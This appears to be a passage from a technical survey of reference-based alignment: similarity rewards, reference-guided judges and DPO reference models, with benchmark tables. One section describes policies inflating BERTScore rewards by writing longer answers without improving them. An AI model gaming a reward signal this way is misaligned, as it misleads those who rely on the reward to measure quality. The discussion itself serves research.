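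$$S(y,y_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{|y_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\; a_i\cdot b_j.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the vectors for the tokens of the answer and the reference, and $|y_{\text{ref}}|$ is the number of tokens in the reference. One training step has four parts:

1. The policy produces $K$ answers to a prompt, usually two.
2. Each answer earns the reward $R = \big(1 + \tfrac{1}{C+|y|}\big)\,S(y,y_{\text{ref}})$, where the constant $C$ controls a small bonus for short answers.
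3. Training subtracts the average reward of the $K$ answers from each one and clips the result, for example to between −0.1 and 0.1.
4. The REINFORCE algorithm multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by this number and updates the policy.

If the two answers earn 0.70 and 0.62, subtracting their average leaves 0.04 and −0.04, and training makes the first answer more likely. Only the order of the scores and the gap between them matter, so the reference can be far better than anything the policy can write. RefAlign has no reward model, and because it has no KL penalty, it needs no reference model either.

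### Whether similar answers are better answers

Similarity works as a reward only if the answers closer to the reference are usually the better ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that the preferred and rejected answers in Anthropic HH have an average BERTScore of 0.054, close to the zero expected for two random sentences. This shows that preferred answers differ from rejected ones, but not that two good answers to the same prompt resemble each other.

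Their second, more direct test used 600 prompts from three datasets. For each prompt, they had a language model write three answers and added a fourth that was rejected or meaningless. BERTScore and a 7-billion-parameter reward model each selected one answer, and GPT-4o compared the two selections. With answers from Zephyr-7B, BERTScore's selection won 23.8% of the time, the reward model's won 27.2%, and 49.0% were ties. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 20.2%, 26.3% and 53.5%.

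Zhao and colleagues summarise this as BERTScore winning or tying in about 70% of cases, which makes it look better than it is. Ties include every case where both methods picked the same answer, which would happen a third of the time if both chose at random among the three genuine answers. Excluding ties, BERTScore won 47% and 43% of comparisons. They also tried four other language models for computing the vectors, and the reward model won more often in nine of the ten combinations overall. BERTScore ranks answers slightly worse than this reward model, though it was not trained on preference data.

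An even cruder measure does surprisingly well. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, counts how many of an answer's word sequences also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that appear in the reference, and BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference, which cuts the score by 63% when the answer is half as long. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was also the one users preferred, on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. With references from five language models, the two matched 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65.1% of the time, and using an 8-billion-parameter reward model matched them 76.7%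 of the time.

Agreement depended strongly on which model wrote the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement. One from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing by length alone. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared.

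### Training on similarity

The table below compares supervised training on the references with training on similarity to them. The first two rows are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 from Zhao and colleagues, who used references from Llama-3.3-70B. The other rows are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks from Chang and colleagues, who used BLEU with GRPO and a mixture of human and model-written references.

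| Starting model | Before training | Supervised training on references | Similarity reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.0 | 31.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 32.5 | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Similarity beat imitation but lost to the reward model in four of the five rows. The last row reverses both results. Chang and colleagues trained the same starting model with the same algorithm on the same 5,000 prompts, using either the reward model or BLEU as the reward, so that comparison is fairly well controlled. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with random rewards, which raised its average only from 34.3 to 35.3, so BLEU must have carried information about quality.

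The reward-model figures in the first two rows are harder to compare. They come from an earlier paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO, and a reward model labelled its training pairs. RefAlign's training used answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, which SimPO's did not, so part of RefAlign's result is a transfer of skill from a larger model to a smaller one.

Zhao and colleagues also used similarity to the reference to train models to state how confident they are. An answer earns extra reward if it is closer to the reference than another answer and has a higher stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their method, RefAlign, reduced the average gap between Llama-2-7B's confidence and its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.02, while a method with a trained reward model reached 0.19. With Mistral-7B, the reward-model method did better, with a gap of 0.02 compared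 with 0.15 for RefAlign.

### Judges that read the reference

A language model judge that reads the reference can recognise a correct answer worded differently, which BLEU can't. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt called RefEval for this purpose. It gives the judge the instruction, the reference and two answers, and tells it to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches the reference, and penalise material that goes beyond it.

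Researchers tested 11 open models as judges on 1,385 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-4o wrote the reference responses. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the two answers reversed the second time.

| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison from earlier work | None | 72.3% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference | The judge's own | 73.3% |
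| The same earlier prompt | GPT-4o's | 74.0% |
| RefEval without its reference instructions | None | 73.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's | 79.1% |

The judge's instructions seem to matter as much as the reference. With the earlier prompt, replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's added only 0.7 points. RefEval scored 5.1 points higher than that prompt with the same references, mostly because it tells the judge how to use them. References also raised agreement among the judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

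### Training with a reference-guided judge

Shi and colleagues then let models train themselves with this kind of judge. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, for about $40. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate these references. In the second, it wrote five answers to each instruction and judged all ten pairings itself. Shi and colleagues then trained it with DPO, using the answer with the best record as the preferred one and the answer with the worst as the rejected one.

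The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with more coding and mathematics. A GPT-4-class model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's on both benchmarks. The rows after the first all start from the imitation stage and differ only in how the second stage picks its pairs.

| Choice of pairs | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
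|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 53.9% | 42.2% | 48.8% | 56.5% |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 56.4% | 52.1% | 50.9% | 67.4% |
| BERTScore | 58.8% | 53.0% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Own judgement, no reference | 67.5% | 53.8% | 65.1% | 71.8% |
| Own judgement, with reference | 73.1% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9% | 58.6% | 66.8% | 72.2% |

The reference-guided judge raised Llama's AlpacaEval score by 19.2 points over imitation alone. The judge without a reference raised it by 13.6, so the reference added 5.6 points. It also added 4.9 points for Llama on Arena-Hard, 4.9 for Qwen on AlpacaEval and 2.3 for Qwen on Arena-Hard. The 2.3-point gain is within Arena-Hard's margin of error of two to three points either way.

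This comes close to the test of a helpful reference set out at the start. Both runs used the same prompts and algorithm and started from the same model, which had already learned from the references by imitation, so the difference shows what the references add when the model uses them again for grading. The result also matches ArmoRM, whose training required preference data. The measurement is the weak point because language models judged all the results, and their standards for a good answer may be similar to DeepSeek-V3's.

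### When the reference tells the judge something new

A reference should help most when its author has more knowledge than the judge. In Shi and colleagues' tests, RefEval raised accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6% for Mistral-7B and from 71.8% to 79.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.3 points, and Qwen-2.5-14B lost 0.9. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.6% with its own references.

Strong judges need a better source of references. A member of the team edited 23 of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks more appealing. The editor saw only the instructions. With these references, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and three other judges improved by about the same amount. But the team had picked the 23 cases because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, so any change in its verdicts on them was likely to be an improvement.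 The gains are therefore weak evidence that human-edited references help strong judges.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in law. For *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, they collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, each pair with a reference answer. They tested five judges, including recent models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, with and without the references. Even Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate judge without references, improved from 86.9% to 91.8% accuracy with them. The table gives the change in accuracy for each kind of task, averaged over the five judges.

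| Kind of task | Example | Pairs | Average change in points | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reciting a statute | 306 | +7.1 | +1.1 to +14.1 |
| Understanding | Extracting a timeline | 228 | +7.8 | +2.6 to +12.1 |
| Analysis | Identifying the disputed issues | 377 | +2.4 | +0.8 to +4.5 |
| Decision | Predicting a sentence | 296 | +9.4 | +5.6 to +15.0 |
| Writing | Drafting an indictment | 124 | +0.6 | −5.2 to +6.1 |

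Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to legal questions having fairly determinate answers, because they rest on specific statutes and precedents. The table supports this explanation, since references helped most with predicting outcomes and least with drafting documents, where many different texts would be acceptable. On writing tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5 fell with references.

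However, these gains are probably overstated. Legal annotators wrote the marking criteria partly from the reference answers, and these criteria determined which answer in each pair counted as better. A judge given the reference is therefore given part of the marking scheme. The contrast between tasks is more reliable than the size of any gain, because annotators followed the same general procedure for all five kinds of task.

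Huang and colleagues tested judges without training a policy on their verdicts. Shi and colleagues' training results are consistent with those findings for coding and mathematics, where the reference-guided judge clearly improved both models. On creative tasks, the judge helped Llama considerably but Qwen much less. Shi and colleagues suspect that using a reference well is harder on open-ended tasks and requires a more extensively trained model.

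### Good answers that differ from the reference

The most common objection to these methods is that a single reference can't represent every good answer. This applies even to questions with only one correct result. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways. A judge can identify equivalent expressions, so judges benefit more than word-overlap metrics when the range of correct answers is narrow.

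Using more references can help. BLEU with several references gives credit for a word sequence that appears in any of them, and Chang and colleagues found that its agreement with users rose as they added references, up to five. The benefit is smaller for judges. Shi and colleagues had each judge compare the same pair several times, with a different reference each time, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five.

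The way training uses the scores also weakens the objection. An unusual but good answer will have a low similarity score, but training subtracts the average score for the same prompt, so the answer still gains probability if the policy's other answers are bad and even less similar to the reference. The objection is stronger once the policy is good, because most of its answers are then acceptable and similarity mainly separates different styles.

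### Overlap and length

A policy can also raise its similarity score without improving its answers. RefAlign's version of BERTScore matches each reference token against the answer and ignores anything extra, so a longer answer has more chances of a match. The bonus for short answers is far too small to prevent this. With $C = 40$, as in the general training runs, lengthening an answer from 100 to 300 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.4%, which a rise in similarity from 0.700 to 0.703 would cancel.

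The trained models wrote longer answers, with Llama-3-8B's average on AlpacaEval rising from 1,977 characters to 2,433. RefAlign's raw win rate with this model was 47.0%, compared with 40.5% for SimPO, but after adjustment for length RefAlign trailed by 38.9% to 44.7%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the tendency toward longer answers and say that other training methods have it too. They consider length acceptable if the content is meaningful, and they found useful advice in the longer answers. The adjusted scores partly support them, since RefAlign still beats imitation by 6.4 points.

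This trick works less well on BLEU because extra words that aren't in the reference lower the score. Chang and colleagues report that human raters found BLEU-trained models about as good as those trained with a reward model, and that the BLEU-trained models' answers were better grounded in fact. They explain that the word sequences an answer shares with the reference are often the right number or the right format. For example, one prompt asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, and the higher-scoring answer had the same figure as the reference, 6.1 billion, and the same two headings.

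### A ceiling at the reference

When the reward is based only on similarity to one reference, no answer can have a higher BLEU score than an exact copy. The same is true of BERTScore, apart from the small length bonus that RefAlign adds. An answer better than the reference therefore gets a lower reward than a copy of the reference would. This would have been a problem for Stiennon and colleagues, whose policy outperformed its references.

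The usual reply is that the policy's answers are still far worse than the references, so it has plenty to learn from them. Shi and colleagues' best Llama model scored 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 84.8% and 94.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references. This reply works for small models with strong teachers, but not for a model that is already as good as the best available references.

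A judge removes the strict ceiling because it can prefer an answer that improves on the reference. RefEval's prompt partly restores the ceiling by discouraging content that the reference lacks. An obvious experiment would be to weaken that instruction as the policy approaches the quality of its references, but Shi and colleagues don't report one.

### Weak and wrong references

The human-written summary of the beach post gets the man's dating history wrong, and a similarity reward would favour a model's summary that repeated the mistake.

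Bad references did similar damage in RefAlign's safety experiment. Zhao and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on two rewards, similarity to a helpful reference and similarity to a harmless one. They first used references from an existing safety dataset, but some were poor. For example, one answer that the dataset marks as the better of two gives the user an invented bank balance of $105.39. They then repeated the training with references from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o compared each model's answers to 83 inappropriate questions with those of Beaver-v3.0, which had gone through three rounds of safety training.

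| Model | More harmless than Beaver | Less harmless | More helpful | Less helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 17% | 64% | 13% | 76% |
| RefAlign, references from the dataset | 14% | 75% | 39% | 45% |
| RefAlign, references from Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 29% | 49% | 35% |

With the dataset's references, the model became more helpful but no more harmless, while the new references improved both. The model also learned from the new references to refuse such questions with a set phrase that Llama often uses. The percentages are rough because there were only 83 questions, but the difference in harmlessness between the two sets of references is too large to be chance.

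Judges seem to tolerate weak references better. Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's references with those of Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model. With these references, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy as a judge was 73.1%, compared with 73.5% with GPT-4o's references and 71.0% with none. Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.4%, about the same as its 83.2% without a reference.

In training, weaker references lowered scores mainly through the imitation stage. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead of DeepSeek-V3, Llama's final AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1% to 44.4%. Most of that gap was present after imitation, when the scores were 53.9% and 28.7%. With the weaker references, training with the reference-guided judge still beat training with the reference-free judge, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. But the 16.6-point gain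 is more than three times the corresponding gain with the better references, mainly because training with the reference-free judge barely improved on imitation, so it may reflect an unlucky run.

A weak reference is usually still roughly right, but in *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested references that were plainly false. They replaced the correct references for factual questions with different names or terms, then asked judges to mark answers strictly by the reference provided. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was plausible. Asking judges to reason step by step or giving them more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random replacements.

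Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to judges relying on their prior knowledge. When the replacement matched the judge's own belief, the drop almost disappeared. The most common error was rejecting an answer that agreed with the false reference. Half the answers in the test match the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, about what GPT-4o scored on SciQ.

In preference training, a judge's failure to follow the reference can protect the policy from bad references. Suppose a dataset contains a false reference and the judge marks answers as right or wrong. A judge like GPT-4o may reject both the true answer, because it doesn't match the reference, and the false one, because it is wrong. All the rewards are then equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt. A judge like GPT-5 would follow the reference and reward the false answer, training the policy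 to repeat the error. Following the reference helps when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken, for instance about a fact that changed after its training. Checking the references is therefore more important with better judges.

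## Weak and mismatched reference models in direct preference optimisation

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the reference model's probabilities determine how much the policy learns from each preference pair. If the reference model ranks many pairs wrongly, training can slow down on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly and make the largest updates on pairs that it already ranks correctly.

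### How the reference model weights each pair

Rafailov and colleagues obtain the DPO loss by putting the reward that the policy implies, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, into the Bradley-Terry loss. The result is easiest to read in terms of two margins:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad m_{\text{ref}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

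The policy margin $m$ is positive if the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The reference margin $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model. For one pair, the DPO loss and its gradient are

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \nabla L = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(-\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}})\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\nabla m.$$

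Each training step raises the policy margin, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets the size of the step. The reference model appears only in this weight, so *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference model a "data weight adjuster".

The table gives the weight for three pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. A margin of −5 means a model is about 150 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one. Margins of 20 are not extreme, because per-token differences add up, and an average difference of 0.1 is enough in a 200-token answer.

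| Policy margin | Reference margin | Weight with the reference | Weight without it ($m_{\text{ref}} = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| −5 | −5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| +5 | +20 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

When the policy's margin is −5 and the reference's is −20, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but learning has slowed because the policy is far above the reference. A pair with a policy margin of +5 and a reference margin of +20 gets more than four times as much weight, because the policy ranks it correctly but less firmly than the reference does. Without a reference, the wrongly ranked pair would get more weight than the correctly ranked one. At the start of ordinary DPO, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every pair has a weight of 0.5.

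The slowdown is a consequence of the KL penalty. If labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the preferred answer's reward is higher by $g$, the loss is lowest at

$$m = m_{\text{ref}} + g/\beta.$$

With a reward gap of $g = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy's margin is 8 above the reference margin. If the reference margin is −20, the best policy's margin is −12, so it still ranks the pair wrongly. Reversing the ranking would take a reward gap above 2. For the same reason, a $\beta$ of 2 left the better beach summary at only 27%. Whether this is a fault depends on how much the reference model's ranking should count.

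### Premature satisfaction

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider the slowdown on wrongly ranked pairs a fault, which they call "premature satisfaction". They calculated reference margins on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 training pairs in which GPT-4 scored the answers. Even a Llama-3-8B model that had already been preference-trained ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly. The supervised models that usually serve as references do worse. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found that two of them ranked about 56% of UltraFeedback's validation pairs wrongly.

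These figures probably overstate the problem. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so a longer answer tends to get a lower probability however good it is. Pan and colleagues report that the shorter answer in an UltraFeedback pair is on average 46.5% shorter than the other. When labelers prefer the longer answer, the reference margin can be negative because of its length alone.

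Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, replaces $m_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, m_{\text{ref}})$. Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly then get the weight they would have without a reference, which raises the weight of the pair at −5 and −20 from 0.18 to 0.62. Pairs with positive reference margins keep their DPO weights, so the pair at +5 and +20 stays at 0.82. The change takes one line of code and adds no training time.

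One experiment compared DPO with HyPO by training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with each method, using the same supervised starting model, reference and settings. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with HyPO, and the policy ranked 55.9% and 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, respectively. DPO with an added supervised loss on the preferred answers had a win rate of 26.1%. The HyPO paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a stronger reference model and adds a constant to every reference margin.

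The controlled test used a $\beta$ of 0.01. At that value, a pair with a policy margin of −5 and a reference margin of −20 gets a weight of 0.46 with the reference and 0.51 without it. Clipping makes little difference to such pairs, so the gain must come mostly from pairs with far more negative reference margins, probably ones in which the preferred answer is much longer. The raw win rate also rose by 6.6 points, compared with 4.5 for the length-adjusted rate. HyPO may therefore work partly by raising the low weight that DPO gives to pairs with long preferred answers.

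HyPO also has a drawback when labels are wrong. Suppose a labeler picked the worse answer by mistake, and the reference margin is −20 because the reference model correctly gives the better answer a higher probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair starts with a weight of 0.50 under DPO and 0.88 under HyPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify this kind of noise.

### Correct ranking and answer quality

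The argument against premature satisfaction assumes that a policy that ranks more pairs correctly will write better answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that this holds only up to a point. They ran DPO on supervised versions of Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, with each model as its own reference, varied $\beta$, and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| $\beta$ | Mistral-7B score | Mistral-7B pairs ranked correctly | Tulu-2-7B score | Tulu-2-7B pairs ranked correctly |
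|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate | 68.0% |

Each reduction in $\beta$, which loosens the constraint keeping the model close to its reference, improved the model's ranking of preference pairs. Its answers also improved at first, but suddenly got worse once $\beta$ became too small. At that point, Tulu-2-7B ranked more than two-thirds of the pairs correctly but no longer produced usable text.

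This is partly because a pair's margin can rise through extreme changes to a few tokens. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token more than that of any other common token, so the policies wrote longer answers. A smaller $\beta$ lowered it further. The KL penalty applies to whole answers, so it does little to prevent an extreme change to a single token.

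### Stronger reference models

The reference model doesn't have to be the policy's starting point. Liu, Liu and Cohan also trained both policies with two stronger references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (20.55 on the benchmark) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40).

| Policy and reference | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with Mistral-v0.2 | 18.74 | **20.25** | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
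| Mistral-7B with Llama-3-70B | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | **15.37** | 11.70 |
| Tulu-2-7B with Mistral-v0.2 | 7.61 | **7.85** | Degenerate | Degenerate | Degenerate |
| Tulu-2-7B with Llama-3-70B | 9.79 | **11.17** | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |

Mistral-7B scored 16.25 at best with itself as the reference model. Using the newer Mistral as the reference raised this to 20.25, while using the much stronger Llama model lowered it to 15.37. Tulu-2-7B scored 10.46 with itself as the reference and 11.17 with Llama, but with Mistral it scored lower than before DPO.

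Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the policy. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu-2-7B comes from Llama 2, an earlier member of the Llama family. The evidence is thin because it covers only four pairings, and they say the field lacks a good way to measure similarity. The benchmark has about 800 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of roughly one point, so Tulu's gain of 0.7 points could be chance. Mistral's gain of 4 points is more convincing, since the newer Mistral beat the best self-referenced result at four of the five values of $\beta$.

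Even that gain probably came mostly from imitating a better model rather than from making better use of preferences. At $\beta = 10$, a reward gap of 0.8 shifts the target margin by only 0.08 from the reference margin, so training mostly teaches the policy to copy the reference model's margins. Yet the run with this setting raised Mistral-7B from 7.57 to 18.74, and the best run came close to the reference model's own score of 20.55.

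Liu, Liu and Cohan weakened the usual reference for Mistral-7B, a supervised model, by withholding the prompt from it. Its probabilities then reflected how natural a text was, but not whether the text answered the question. The best score fell from 16.25 to 13.63.

### Training without a reference model

Leaving out the reference model sets every reference margin to zero, which is equivalent to using a reference that gives every string the same probability. The best policy then becomes $\pi \propto \exp(r/\beta)$, and only the learned reward, which comes from a limited set of comparisons, favours fluent text. In Liu, Liu and Cohan's test, this version of DPO ranked 69.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for ordinary DPO. But it scored only 12.84, and its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for ordinary DPO.

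Practical methods without a reference model add something in its place. The best-known, SimPO, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big).$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $|y|$ stops longer answers from being penalised simply for their length. The constant $\gamma$ acts as a positive reference margin that is the same for all pairs, so the preferred answer has to lead by a clear amount before learning slows.

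The argument for SimPO is that the policy generates its answers without a reference model, so training should improve the policy's own probabilities. Training also needs only one model in memory, and the results are often better. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared SimPO with DPO in four settings, and SimPO had the higher length-adjusted win rate in all of them, by 4.1 to 7.4 points.

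SimPO's advantage over DPO may come from handling length better rather than from dropping the reference. Pan and colleagues found that SimPO clearly beat DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs but did slightly worse on pairs the policy had generated. The policy's own answers differed much less in length, by 22% to 30% on average, so dividing by length had less to correct. Liu, Liu and Cohan's version, which has neither the division nor the constant, performed poorly, which fits this explanation.

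Jang and colleagues found that SimPO's performance is highly sensitive to $\gamma$, whose best value changes with the model and dataset. A full search took 18 runs and 27 hours on their hardware, compared with three runs and six hours for DPO. Without a reference model as an anchor, the policy might also lose other abilities. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a general knowledge test fell from 62.4% to 54.6% after SimPO and to 58.1% after DPO. Its score on logic puzzles fell from 10.9% to 3.3% after SimPO and to 7.2% after DPO. However, its accuracy on school mathematics fell further after DPO, from 78.1% to 51.2%, compared with 56.6% after SimPO.

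### A reference model trained on the same pairs

Pan and colleagues' method produces a better reference without an outside model. Pre-DPO has two rounds:

1. Train the supervised model on the preference pairs, with either DPO or SimPO.
2. Go back to the supervised model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the model from the first round as the reference.

The policy and the reference now differ from the start, so pairs can start with different weights. Suppose the supervised model's margin on a pair is −20 and $\beta = 0.1$. If the first round raised the margin to −5, the pair starts the second round with a weight of 0.82. If the first round left the margin at −20, the weight is 0.50, and if it lowered the margin to −30, the weight is 0.27. The second round therefore starts with more weight on the pairs whose margins the first round raised.

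The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

The second round raised scores in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. Extra training doesn't seem to explain the gain. A second pass of ordinary DPO through the data changed the two Llama models' scores by +0.5 and −1.1 points, whereas Pre-DPO added 2.0 and 3.0.

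In theory the two rounds should achieve nothing that one can't. If both used DPO and reached their exact solutions, with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the final policy would be

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\big(r/\beta_1 + r/\beta_2\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original supervised model. A single round with $1/\beta = 1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2$ has the same solution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the best settings were 0.005 in the first round and 0.2 in the second, which together equal a single round at 0.0049. The gain of 2.6 points over DPO at 0.005 must therefore come from the path that training takes, or from chance, and not from a different target. This is plausible because training stops after one pass, well short of the exact solution.

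Pan and colleagues argue that the reference works best on pairs it has learned from. They split UltraFeedback into halves and trained Qwen2.5-3B on one half, with a reference trained on either the same half or the other one. On the first half, the win rate was 13.9% with a reference trained on the same half, 12.9% with one trained on the other half and 11.6% with the supervised model as the reference. On the second half, the figures were 14.1%, 13.8% and 13.9%. The reference trained on the same half did better than the one trained on the other half both times, which supports their argument, but only by 1.0 and 0.3 percentage points.

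### A reference built from preferred and rejected answers

IRPO, the method Jang and colleagues propose, replaces the reference model with an estimate of where the preferred answers came from. Let $\pi_w$ be the unknown distribution that produced the preferred answers and $\pi_l$ the one that produced the rejected answers. Their objective penalises divergence from $\pi_w$ and lowers the reward of answers that are likely under $\pi_l$:

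$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\pi_l(y\mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w).$$

Together, the two changes amount to using $\pi_w/\pi_l$ as the reference model. Both distributions are unknown, but only their ratio is needed. Jang and colleagues train a discriminator $d(x,y)$ to estimate the probability that an answer is a preferred one, then use $d/(1-d)$ to estimate the ratio. If the discriminator gives 0.8 for the preferred answer and 0.3 for the rejected one, the reference margin is $\log 4 - \log 0.43 = 2.2$. A good discriminator makes the reference margin positive for most pairs, which largely removes the problem of wrongly ranked pairs.

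But reference margins of this size have little effect. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy margin of −5, a reference margin of 2.2 raises the weight only from 0.62 to 0.67. Unless the discriminator is extremely confident, IRPO is close to training with no reference. The results fit this reading, since the plain version wrote long answers and its raw win rate was higher than its length-adjusted win rate in all four settings. Jang and colleagues also tested a version that divides by length, as SimPO does.

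| Setting | DPO | IRPO | IRPO divided by length | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first dataset | 39.0% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second dataset | 46.6% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Base | 15.1% | 12.9% | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.4% | 28.1% | 28.0% | 32.8% |

Plain IRPO lost to DPO on Mistral-7B-Base, although Jang and colleagues write that IRPO consistently outperforms DPO. On Arena-Hard, after adjustment for style, the length-normalised version beat DPO in only one of the four settings. IRPO's main advantage is convenience. It has no $\gamma$ to tune, so a full search took 11 hours, compared with 27 for SimPO.

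### References that rarely produce good answers

A reference model can also do harm by giving good answers almost no probability, a problem Cha and Cho (2025) study in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model usually keeps the common kinds of answer and loses the rare ones. Developers often distil first and then run preference training on the small model, which also serves as the reference. Cha and Cho argue for running preference training before distillation.

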